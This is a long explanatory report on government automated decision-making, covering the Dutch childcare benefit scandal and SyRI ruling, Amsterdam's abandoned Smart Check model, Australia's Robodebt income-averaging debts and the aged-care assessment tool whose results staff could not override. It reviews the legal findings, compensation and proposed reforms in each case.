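The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines of €2.75 million on the finance minister, who had accepted the findings. The nationality indicator accounted for €1 million, and the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud for another €1 million. In one of those searches, the tax authority pulled the records of all 6,074 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit. Amnesty International reports that the alert behind the search concerned 120 to 150 people. The remaining €750,000 was for continuing to store the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which the tax authority did not need.

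Outside supervision was slow partly because the tax authority gave the regulator wrong answers. In July 2017 its director-general said that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were untrue, and the tax authority did not correct them until April 2019.

In April 2022 the regulator imposed a larger fine, of €3.7 million, over a fraud blacklist known as FSV, according to *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline by the law firm Holla. The tax authority had used the list to record proven and suspected fraud by more than 244,000 people, and staff consulted it when they built risk models. According to a breakdown sent to the Tweede Kamer, €450,000 of the fine was for failing to consult the authority's own data protection officer during the impact assessment. The childcare model had a similar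 gap. Managers stopped it for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The government told the Tweede Kamer that they did not adopt its impact assessment until March 2021.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A full parliamentary inquiry found in February 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The inquiry also criticised the tax authority for treating a high score as a sign of fraud, when the model was designed to find applications likely to contain mistakes. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the inquiry warned that the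 same thing could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed their attitude to constitutional rights.

Compensation has taken years. The government reported to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that by the end of 2025 the organisation responsible had assessed all of the more than 69,000 parents who had applied for redress. Each parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. This stage would have cost about €2.8 billion if every applicant had been recognised, so the actual sum is lower. The total bill also includes compensation for further losses, help with debts, support from municipalities, and separate schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives, according to the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). In July 2026 the state secretary responsible wrote to parliament about a new court ruling and press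 reports that the state might have overcompensated some people.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court had already ruled on risk scoring in February 2020, five months before the regulator's report. The case concerned a different system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the government used to combine data from several agencies and look for fraud involving social security, allowances and taxes. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) explains that the system scored people and marked those with the highest scores as worth investigating. The responsible agency then received the data and the score, and could check records, visit the person's home or hold a hearing before imposing a penalty. As with the childcare model, a person made any decision to cut a benefit.

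The government's opponents relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with this right only if it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud is a pressing social need but found that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the court held that a government introducing new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right.

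The court gave heavy weight to SyRI's secrecy. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them. As a result, the judges could not test the state's description of the system, and a person with a high score could not find out how it was produced. The court also saw a risk of discrimination in the use of SyRI in poor neighbourhoods and lacked the information to rule it out. It declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

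The state's argument about gaming has some merit, since a fraudster who knew that the model looked at hourly rates could declare a lower one. But that risk justifies withholding the indicators only from the public, because judges and regulators can examine them in confidence. It also does not explain why the tax authority's own reviewers could not see the reasons the childcare model had selected a file.

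The judgment's most useful point for other agencies is that selecting people for investigation needs its own legal justification, even if no benefit changes until an official has looked at the file. The official's review is therefore only a partial defence of a scoring system.

### The public register

The main Dutch response to secrecy is the Algorithm Register, a public website on which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. *Maatschappelijke partners presenteren 5 sterren-model* (2024), by the Open State Foundation, a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, estimated that after two years the register contained only 2% of the government algorithms that significantly affect people. National ministries had published 4% of the entries.

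The register has grown since then. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026, and 513 organisations had joined by June 2026. These figures do not show how complete the register is, because no one has a reliable count of the algorithms that ought to be in it. The number of organisations doesn't help much either, because each counts once whether it has published one entry or all of its algorithms.

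Under pressure from parliament, ministries promised in 2025 to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The Ministerie van Financiën (2025) reported that the tax authority had no high-risk systems but had 84 in the next category, other algorithms with a significant impact, which it planned to register in 2025. The benefits agency, now separate from the tax authority, was among the last due to finish, in 2026, although its model had helped to prompt the register.

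Even after an agency lists a system in a public register, someone still has to check whether it is lawful. In August 2025 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax authority to plan a review of its automated selection tools (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The review was to cover Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions taken without meaningful human intervention. The regulator has also published a guide to meaningful human intervention. The tax authority delivered its plan on time that December, more than five years after it had shut down the childcare model.

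### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam tried to show that a city could build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. In 2021 it began work on Smart Check, which examined social assistance applications and flagged some for further investigation. City officials followed the emerging advice on responsible AI and spent a great deal of time and money on the project. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished their account in June 2025.

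According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, Smart Check used 15 data points, compared with several dozen in the childcare model, and the city trained it on historical data. An enforcement department employee checked each application it flagged. The city analysed the model for bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other sensitive characteristics, and the entry presented the results as an advantage of the new approach.

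The model learned which applications had required further investigation in the past. Whether to investigate was partly the caseworker's choice, so the historical data reflected caseworkers' suspicions as well as applicants' errors. If caseworkers had scrutinized one group more closely, a model trained on their files could reproduce that pattern even with no sensitive characteristic among its inputs.

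Early tests showed bias, and the city revised the model. It then ran a pilot on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to a summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it. The earlier analysis was not enough to predict how the model would treat applicants in the pilot.

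Amsterdam still handled its model far better than the tax authority handled the childcare one. It checked for discrimination before launch, ran the first live use as a trial, and stopped when the trial failed. The tax authority ran its model for more than six years, and stopped using it monthly in November 2019 only because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. When the journalists made a public records request, Amsterdam released several versions of Smart Check and data on how it had scored real applicants, so outsiders could examine the city's conclusions.

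## Robodebt: automated debts with no legal basis

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that could not show that they owed anything. The scheme was simpler than the Dutch risk model or even Michigan's logic trees, since its central step was to divide a person's yearly pay by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme and ran it through Centrelink, its benefits service. Before the launch, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that the calculation might be unlawful.

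### From a tax record to a debt

People on income support in Australia report their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office instead records the pay that employers report for longer periods, such as a year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Justice Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment approving compensation, described how Robodebt combined these records.

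The program took a person's pay from the tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the averaged amounts implied an overpayment, Centrelink automatically sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update the figures by a set date, or Centrelink would rely on the tax data. If the person sent nothing, or not enough to explain the gap, the program recalculated the benefit using the averaged amounts instead of the reported income and sent a demand for the difference. The government could then add a penalty, seize a tax refund, take money from a bank account or go to court. Private debt collectors pursued some of the debts.

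Tom, an imaginary shop assistant, works full time from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $2,000 a fortnight. The shop then has no shifts for him but keeps him on its books as a casual worker. From January to June he claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

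| | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July–December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January–June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income for the tax year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit due, January–June | 13 × $500 = $6,500 | 13 × $50 = $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

At an assumed income of $1,000 a fortnight, Tom loses $450 of each payment and keeps $50. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a debt of $5,850, even though he reported all his income correctly.

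Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who move in and out of work rarely do. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the public inquiry that followed, wrote on the blog Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Carney (2026) writes in the law journal article *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the departments already held data showing that many recipients' incomes were uneven.

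The letters also reversed the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt ordinarily has to show that the person owes it, but Centrelink had only a suspicion and left Tom to disprove it. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and Murphy noted that people often had great difficulty producing payslips, bank statements and employers' letters from years before. Tom had to find evidence that he earned nothing. If a person didn't respond, Robodebt treated the debt as confirmed. That conclusion was less damaging than the finding of fraud that Michigan's program drew from silence, but it had equally little evidence behind it.

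### Why the debts were invalid

Australian law lets the government recover a benefit payment if the person was not entitled to it. Where the payment depends on fortnightly income, the government needs evidence of what the person earned in the relevant fortnight. A yearly total is not enough on its own, because many patterns of work add up to the same sum. Tom could have earned his $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights or entirely in the first 13.

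In 2021 the Federal Court declared debt decisions invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data to conclude that someone had earned more than they reported. The declaration does not cover cases in which the government had other evidence, such as proof that the person earned a constant wage throughout the period, or debts that Centrelink calculated from payslips and bank statements, even if a Robodebt letter had prompted the person to send them. Lawyers for the victims argued that the unlawful scheme tainted those debts too. Justice Murphy thought the argument would probably fail, which left about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the case without compensation.

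Carney identifies three legal faults in Robodebt: it used average income instead of actual income, reversed the burden of proof, and failed to apply the correct standard of proof. Together, these faults meant that no real evidence supported the decisions, and in administrative law a decision without evidence is irrational.

Since 2001, social security law has allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, as the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) points out. The same faults would have made Tom's debt invalid if an official had averaged his pay by hand. Automation let the department repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and nobody looked at Tom's file who might have asked him whether he had worked all year.

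### What officials knew before the launch

According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, a Human Services minute of June 2014 set out the scheme's main features without identifying legislation as a barrier. Social Services then asked its own lawyers, who advised in late 2014 that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

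In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, received a briefing that included advice from the Department of Social Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March the draft Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging or any legal risk, and it stated that no legislation was needed. It also stated that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as part of a package expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

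This account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Justice Beach quoted it at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Holmes found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew that the plan still involved averaging and that his department had wanted a new law, but he did not ask why the advice had apparently changed within weeks.

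She also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal. It made a similar finding against a Social Services official over events in 2017 and cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because their key admissions during its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

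Morrison welcomed the outcome. In a statement reported in AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, he said that the departmental advice he had relied on was wrong, and that ministers must be able to rely on such advice. This defence has some force against an accusation of corruption, but less against Holmes's criticism, because Morrison had received two contradictory pieces of advice and followed the second without asking about the first.

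### The checks that failed

By the end of 2016, newspapers and advocates were questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality, and in January 2017 Human Services paused it to fix problems with how it worked. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had said on television that people who owed money might end up in prison. Holmes found that he later used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which she called an abuse of power. She thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the start of 2017.

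Several institutions could still have stopped the scheme. The departments' own lawyers had the 2014 advice, but *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that Holmes found the in-house legal teams were "compromised". Holmes recommended that the departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record their reasons for not doing so, which would make it harder to let an unwelcome opinion lapse.

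The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on his own initiative in early 2017. Social Services gave his office the 2014 advice along with new, more favourable advice. Social Services said the old advice concerned an earlier version of the plan, which Human Services had since changed. Holmes found that this explanation was false, that the new advice was wrong, and that its author had written it under pressure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

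The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not raise doubts about the legality of averaging. The Ombudsman's office had essentially accepted the account of the law given by the departments it was investigating, and their deception does not entirely excuse the omission. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, Holmes criticised the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, for neither commissioning nor recommending outside legal advice, and found that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

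Human Services resumed the scheme after the report. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), Human Services carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so four-fifths of them came after critics had publicly identified the problem.

Individual appeals succeeded but did not protect anyone else. Up to the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaged tax data as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government neither stopped averaging nor appealed to a court, which could have decided the question for everyone. Murphy observed that either step could have avoided the hardship and distress. The Royal Commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-instance rulings with significant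 legal conclusions, so that a claimant facing the same kind of debt could find and cite them.

### The court cases and the money

The scheme ended when the government could no longer defend it legally. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. A law firm, Gordon Legal, filed a class action on 19 November. Eight days later, in the test case *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to a court declaration that the debt in dispute was invalid. According to the declaration, the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that the person owed the money.

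The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund what it had collected on debts calculated by averaging, and it later cancelled the unpaid ones. It still resisted the class action, arguing that some people had been overpaid, even if averaging could not prove it. The two sides settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020.

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts demanded through averaging | At least $1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
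| Money collected, which the government promised to refund | About $751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, approved June 2021 | $112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 eligible |
| Second settlement, approved June 2026 | Up to $548.5 million, including costs | About 116,000 registered |

Carney, citing the Royal Commission, gives a higher count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, but nearly the same total value. He puts the overall cost at $2.4 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts.

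The first settlement mainly compensated people for the time the government had held their money, and averaged less than $300 per eligible person. Murphy approved this modest sum partly because he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class sought to appeal, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. This is a civil wrong in which an official breaks the law, knowing that the act is unlawful and likely to hurt someone, or not caring whether it is. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, before a court heard the appeal.

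Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". He thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the period after the start of 2017 than for 2015. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

Under the new settlement, most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those from whom the government collected money can take $1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Claimants who are individually assessed can receive up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to $20,000 for some other kinds of distress. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt, and people close to the dead can now claim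 for psychiatric illness. The administrators expect to finish making the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

Unlike in 2021, people had to register to receive anything. One objector argued that the poorest and most vulnerable class members were the least likely to realise this, especially since they had not needed to register the first time. Any leftover compensation money returns to the government.

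### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, and that departments should disclose the automation on their websites, explain in plain language how it works, and make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

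Publishing the business rules would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt. A tax accountant or welfare lawyer who read that Centrelink divided annual income into equal fortnights would have quickly seen the flaw. A general notice that Centrelink used automation would not have revealed it.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, either outright or in principle, and committed to a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for automated decisions. It has acted on other recommendations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had implemented the inquiry's changes to the budget process and to the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Commission considered these changes enough to prevent the misconduct it had found. Carney, however, concludes that the reforms as a whole restore adequate ways to correct individual decisions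 but neglect harm that a system does to many people at once.

The framework began with a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 Acts with provisions authorising automated decisions, in fields including social services, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Parliament had added these provisions one at a time. Some simply allow a computer to decide, while others attach safeguards.

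The department defended automation as a remedy for human error. It argued that officials make mistakes because legislation is complicated and changes often, and because agencies have high staff turnover and limited time for training. A well-designed system can treat similar cases alike and decide in seconds, which matters to people waiting for a payment or a visa. The department weighed these benefits against the risks of biased data, mistakes in translating law into code, staff losing their skills, and rigid rules replacing judgement on the merits. It also conceded that people can suffer considerable harm before a tribunal or court stops an unlawful practice, as Robodebt had shown.

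Officials were more cautious about disclosure and scope. They suggested exemptions for national security and trade secrets, and doubted that published code would mean much to the general public, though a summary of the business rules might. A law covering every administrative action could also burden agencies without clearly benefiting individuals. But a law covering only decisions could be too narrow, because Australian courts generally treat only a final, determinative step as a "decision". Under that definition, a computer that recommends a refusal has not made a decision if an official signs the refusal, even if the official does no real analysis. The consultation paper acknowledged that some automated steps influence the outcome so heavily that they may need the same safeguards as decisions.

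### Express authority to automate

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, updated in March 2026, requires express legislative authority for any system that makes an administrative decision under legislation. Agencies should consult the Attorney-General's Department first, and take its advice before asking for a clause that would let a system exercise discretion or make an evaluative judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees will also check whether such a clause would lead to fixed criteria in cases that need individual consideration.

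The guidance is a starting point for drafting. It has no legal force and is not a statement of official policy. The requirement applies only when the system itself makes the decision, so an agency that has an official sign off at the end may not need authority to automate. The requirement would not have prevented Robodebt, because social security law already allowed computers to make decisions. Its main value is that ministers must ask parliament openly for the power to automate, so members can question them about it.

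A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (July 2026). The bill's explanatory memorandum defines the term to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

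Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgement and affect people's most basic rights. He wanted much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, and he warned that automated decisions under the scheme would be harder to review. The government argues that automation makes decisions faster and more consistent. This argument applies to disability support too, but it is strongest where the law sets a formula, and the new clause is aimed at decisions for which the law sets no formula.

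The clause would also change the legal position of someone like Rosa, the claimant whose refusal was unlawful because nobody had considered hardship. If her statute contained similar wording, the department could argue that parliament had allowed the program to exercise the discretion. She could still challenge whether the program had really considered hardship, but the absence of a human decision-maker would no longer be a fault in itself.

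Parliament and the public also need to know where agencies already automate decisions. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to do so. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published its policies or guidelines on the practice, iTnews reported. In July the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, as one of five AI safety priorities. It had first promised a framework more than two and a half years earlier.

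Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she argues that without a general law, parliament is left to repair systems one at a time after people complain, as happened with an aged-care assessment tool whose results staff could not override. Her bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automation and would give people a fast right of review. For high-risk decisions, it would also require human oversight and the power to override the result. She cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but the respondents had taken part in her own consultation, so the figure may not represent the wider public.

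According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would also have to carry out risk assessments and explain automated decisions to the people affected. The bill would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions, which puts it at odds with the disability insurance bill. It would regulate the powers to automate that agencies have under other laws, without giving them new ones.

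A risk assessment would have been a weak defence against Robodebt if the officials who left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal had also written the assessment. An outside auditor with access to the program, as envisaged in recommendation 17.2, would have been harder to mislead. The government has said that its work on the framework will inform its decision about such a body, so the delay to the framework also delays that decision.

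On 5 November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, published *Computer Says No*, a report warning that the government risked repeating Robodebt. It called for compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body with powers to investigate them. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report on the warning, said the Attorney-General's Department had still not announced when it would release a draft of its framework. Chaney's bill was still before the House of Representatives.

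## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: a result staff could not override

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which Kate Chaney criticised when she introduced her bill, is a digital questionnaire connected to two algorithms. It controls access to Support at Home, a federal program that pays for help with tasks such as showering, dressing and cleaning so that older people can stay in their own homes. Unlike Robodebt's debts, the tool's results have a basis in law, and a trained assessor visits or phones each applicant. But since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept the level of funding the tool produces, even when they think it is wrong.

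### From a home visit to a funding class

The federal health department hires outside organisations to carry out the assessments. Their five-year contracts are worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars, according to *Aged care single assessment system* by the ANAO, the national audit office.

The assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and records what they can do for themselves and how much help they already have. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests. In a 2023 trial, the tests covered mobility, memory, continence and depression, and included a cognitive test for Indigenous people. The assessor can add written notes, but officials told a Senate inquiry that the algorithm does not use them, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If the assessor writes that a man often leaves the gas on, the note will help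 her draw up his support plan but will not affect his funding unless a scored question captures the same problem.

The first algorithm sets the funding class in three stages, according to staff guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law. The stages cover, in turn, the person's functional abilities, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar results. The department says the algorithm is not AI, because it follows rules.

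The eight classes are worth from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. Someone placed one class too low loses between $5,300 and $20,000 worth of care a year, depending on where they are on the scale.

A second algorithm determines how urgently the person needs help, and therefore how long she waits for funding. The target wait ranges from one month to seven or eight, according to *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission from the Inspector-General of Aged Care, whose office monitors the government's aged-care reforms. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place. The median time between applying for help and starting ongoing services was 347 days.

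### How assessors lost the power to override

Work on the tool began in 2020. The following year, a royal commission into aged care recommended a single assessment process for the whole system. In a small trial in 2022, assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override the result. In a larger trial from April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 real assessments, which the department used to develop the funding classes.

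The department asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, whether the data from the larger trial were good enough. In its review, which is among the released papers, the firm mainly considered a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. The firm did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace human decision-makers, and it urged the department to validate the data further. The trial therefore gives some support to the questionnaire but very little to the later decision to make its result final.

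Officials told the Senate that the government made that decision while preparing the 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. HelloCare (2025) reported that a May 2025 workforce guide still let them accept or adjust the tool's results. The department planned to issue the revised manual on 31 October, the day before the new system started, and prepared a script for phoning the assessment organisations.

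The new manual permits an override only for certain purposes, such as recommending end-of-life support, another short-term pathway or a nursing home. Assessors may not use an override to move someone from class 3 to class 4. The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. The department said it would monitor the function's use and raise improper overrides with the contractors.

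The department told staff that they had no choice under the law, because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each class and does not allow a different class. This explains why an individual assessor cannot depart from the result, but it does not justify the policy, because the government wrote the Rules.

The department argues that the algorithm makes funding consistent, so that people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same amount. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that the old system gave people with similar clinical needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20 to 25% of home care packages at level four, the highest level in the old program, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that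 some people had received more than they needed.

The regional figures are the better evidence, because differences in need are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The unspent money is harder to interpret, because people who cannot find a provider may also leave funds unused. The department has a fair point about limited budgets, since money that one person doesn't need could have helped another when 100,000 people are waiting.

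However, a tool that treats people consistently can still make the same mistake about all of them. The Inspector-General of Aged Care argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability at the start, before it considers cognitive impairment. A woman with dementia may be physically able to shower but need supervision to do so safely. If the tool counts her as independent, it will underfund everyone like her, and an assessor who sees the problem cannot correct it.

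Some inconsistency also remains because the tool's result depends on the answers assessors enter. Pugh acknowledged that it is "only as strong as the information entered into it". Around 24% of assessments take place by phone, so the assessor cannot see how the person moves around her home. Assessors can still change the answers before a decision, so one who thinks a result is wrong might be tempted to adjust them until the class looks right. That would restore the old discretion in a form nobody could audit.

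David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what purpose the official who signs the decision served if she could not change it. Julia Atkinson, another senior official, called the role "a point of check and balance". She said the official's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that it accurately represents the person assessed. The human in the loop therefore approves the inputs but must accept the output.

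### Review requests and complaints

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department received 989 requests to review decisions between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures do not account for the other 65 finalised requests.

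Of the 224 decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. That share can't be applied to all results, because people ask for a review when they have reason to think that something has gone wrong. The small number of requests also doesn't show that most people are satisfied. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If assessments continued at that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 led to a request, which is even lower than the appeal rates in Michigan and the Netherlands.

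HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that some families are afraid to ask for a review because the department might lower the person's class. Others don't know which answers led to the result, so they have little basis for challenging it.

One complaint in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's later report concerned a woman with a progressive neurological disease. Her family said the system had given her a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her considerable needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). The complaint was about priority rather than funding, and one case does not show how often this happens. Similar problems had already led the government to announce a priority pathway on 3 June for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help.

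The department has tended to blame wrong results on the assessors' answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that it had "missed the point". In the dementia example, the woman would get too little even if the assessor answered every question correctly, so better training and checking would not be enough.

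### The inquiries of 2026

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026. At first his office examined how the department made, communicated and reviewed decisions that people had complained about, but not the algorithm itself. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from a motor neurone disease charity, called on him to examine the system itself.

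In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner supported the Ombudsman's investigation. They were concerned that data patterns can produce unequal results that are hard to notice or challenge, even if a tool does not explicitly use age or another protected characteristic. They did not claim that this tool was discriminatory. They also said that the public institutions that introduce such systems remain responsible.

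In June, health officials admitted that there had been no consultation on the final algorithm (Rintoul, *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*). On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill introduced by Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, that would let qualified assessors change a result they consider wrong in their clinical judgement. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the result was wrong. It needed the approval of the House of Representatives to become law.

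On the day of the Senate vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a narrower change that would let assessment organisations refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured the person's needs. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with complaints, called this "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail, including on appeals. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought the change fell well short of human override. She recommended that, by 31 December 2026, the government let clinical assessors override inappropriate results, and pointed out that Australia already trusts clinicians to decide who needs support in other federal programs, such as Medicare's care for chronic disease.

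In a report published on 26 October, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the Robodebt inquiry's two recommendations on automated decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the assessments completed in 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This finding weakens the department's case for consistency, which depends on assessors entering reliable answers.

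The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the algorithm's equations can be read and checked, unlike the workings of many machine-learning models, but the department had not published all of them. The Rules contain the first two stages but omit the third stage's regression equations, which are statistical formulas that weigh several factors together. An applicant therefore could not have worked out her own class from the Rules. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

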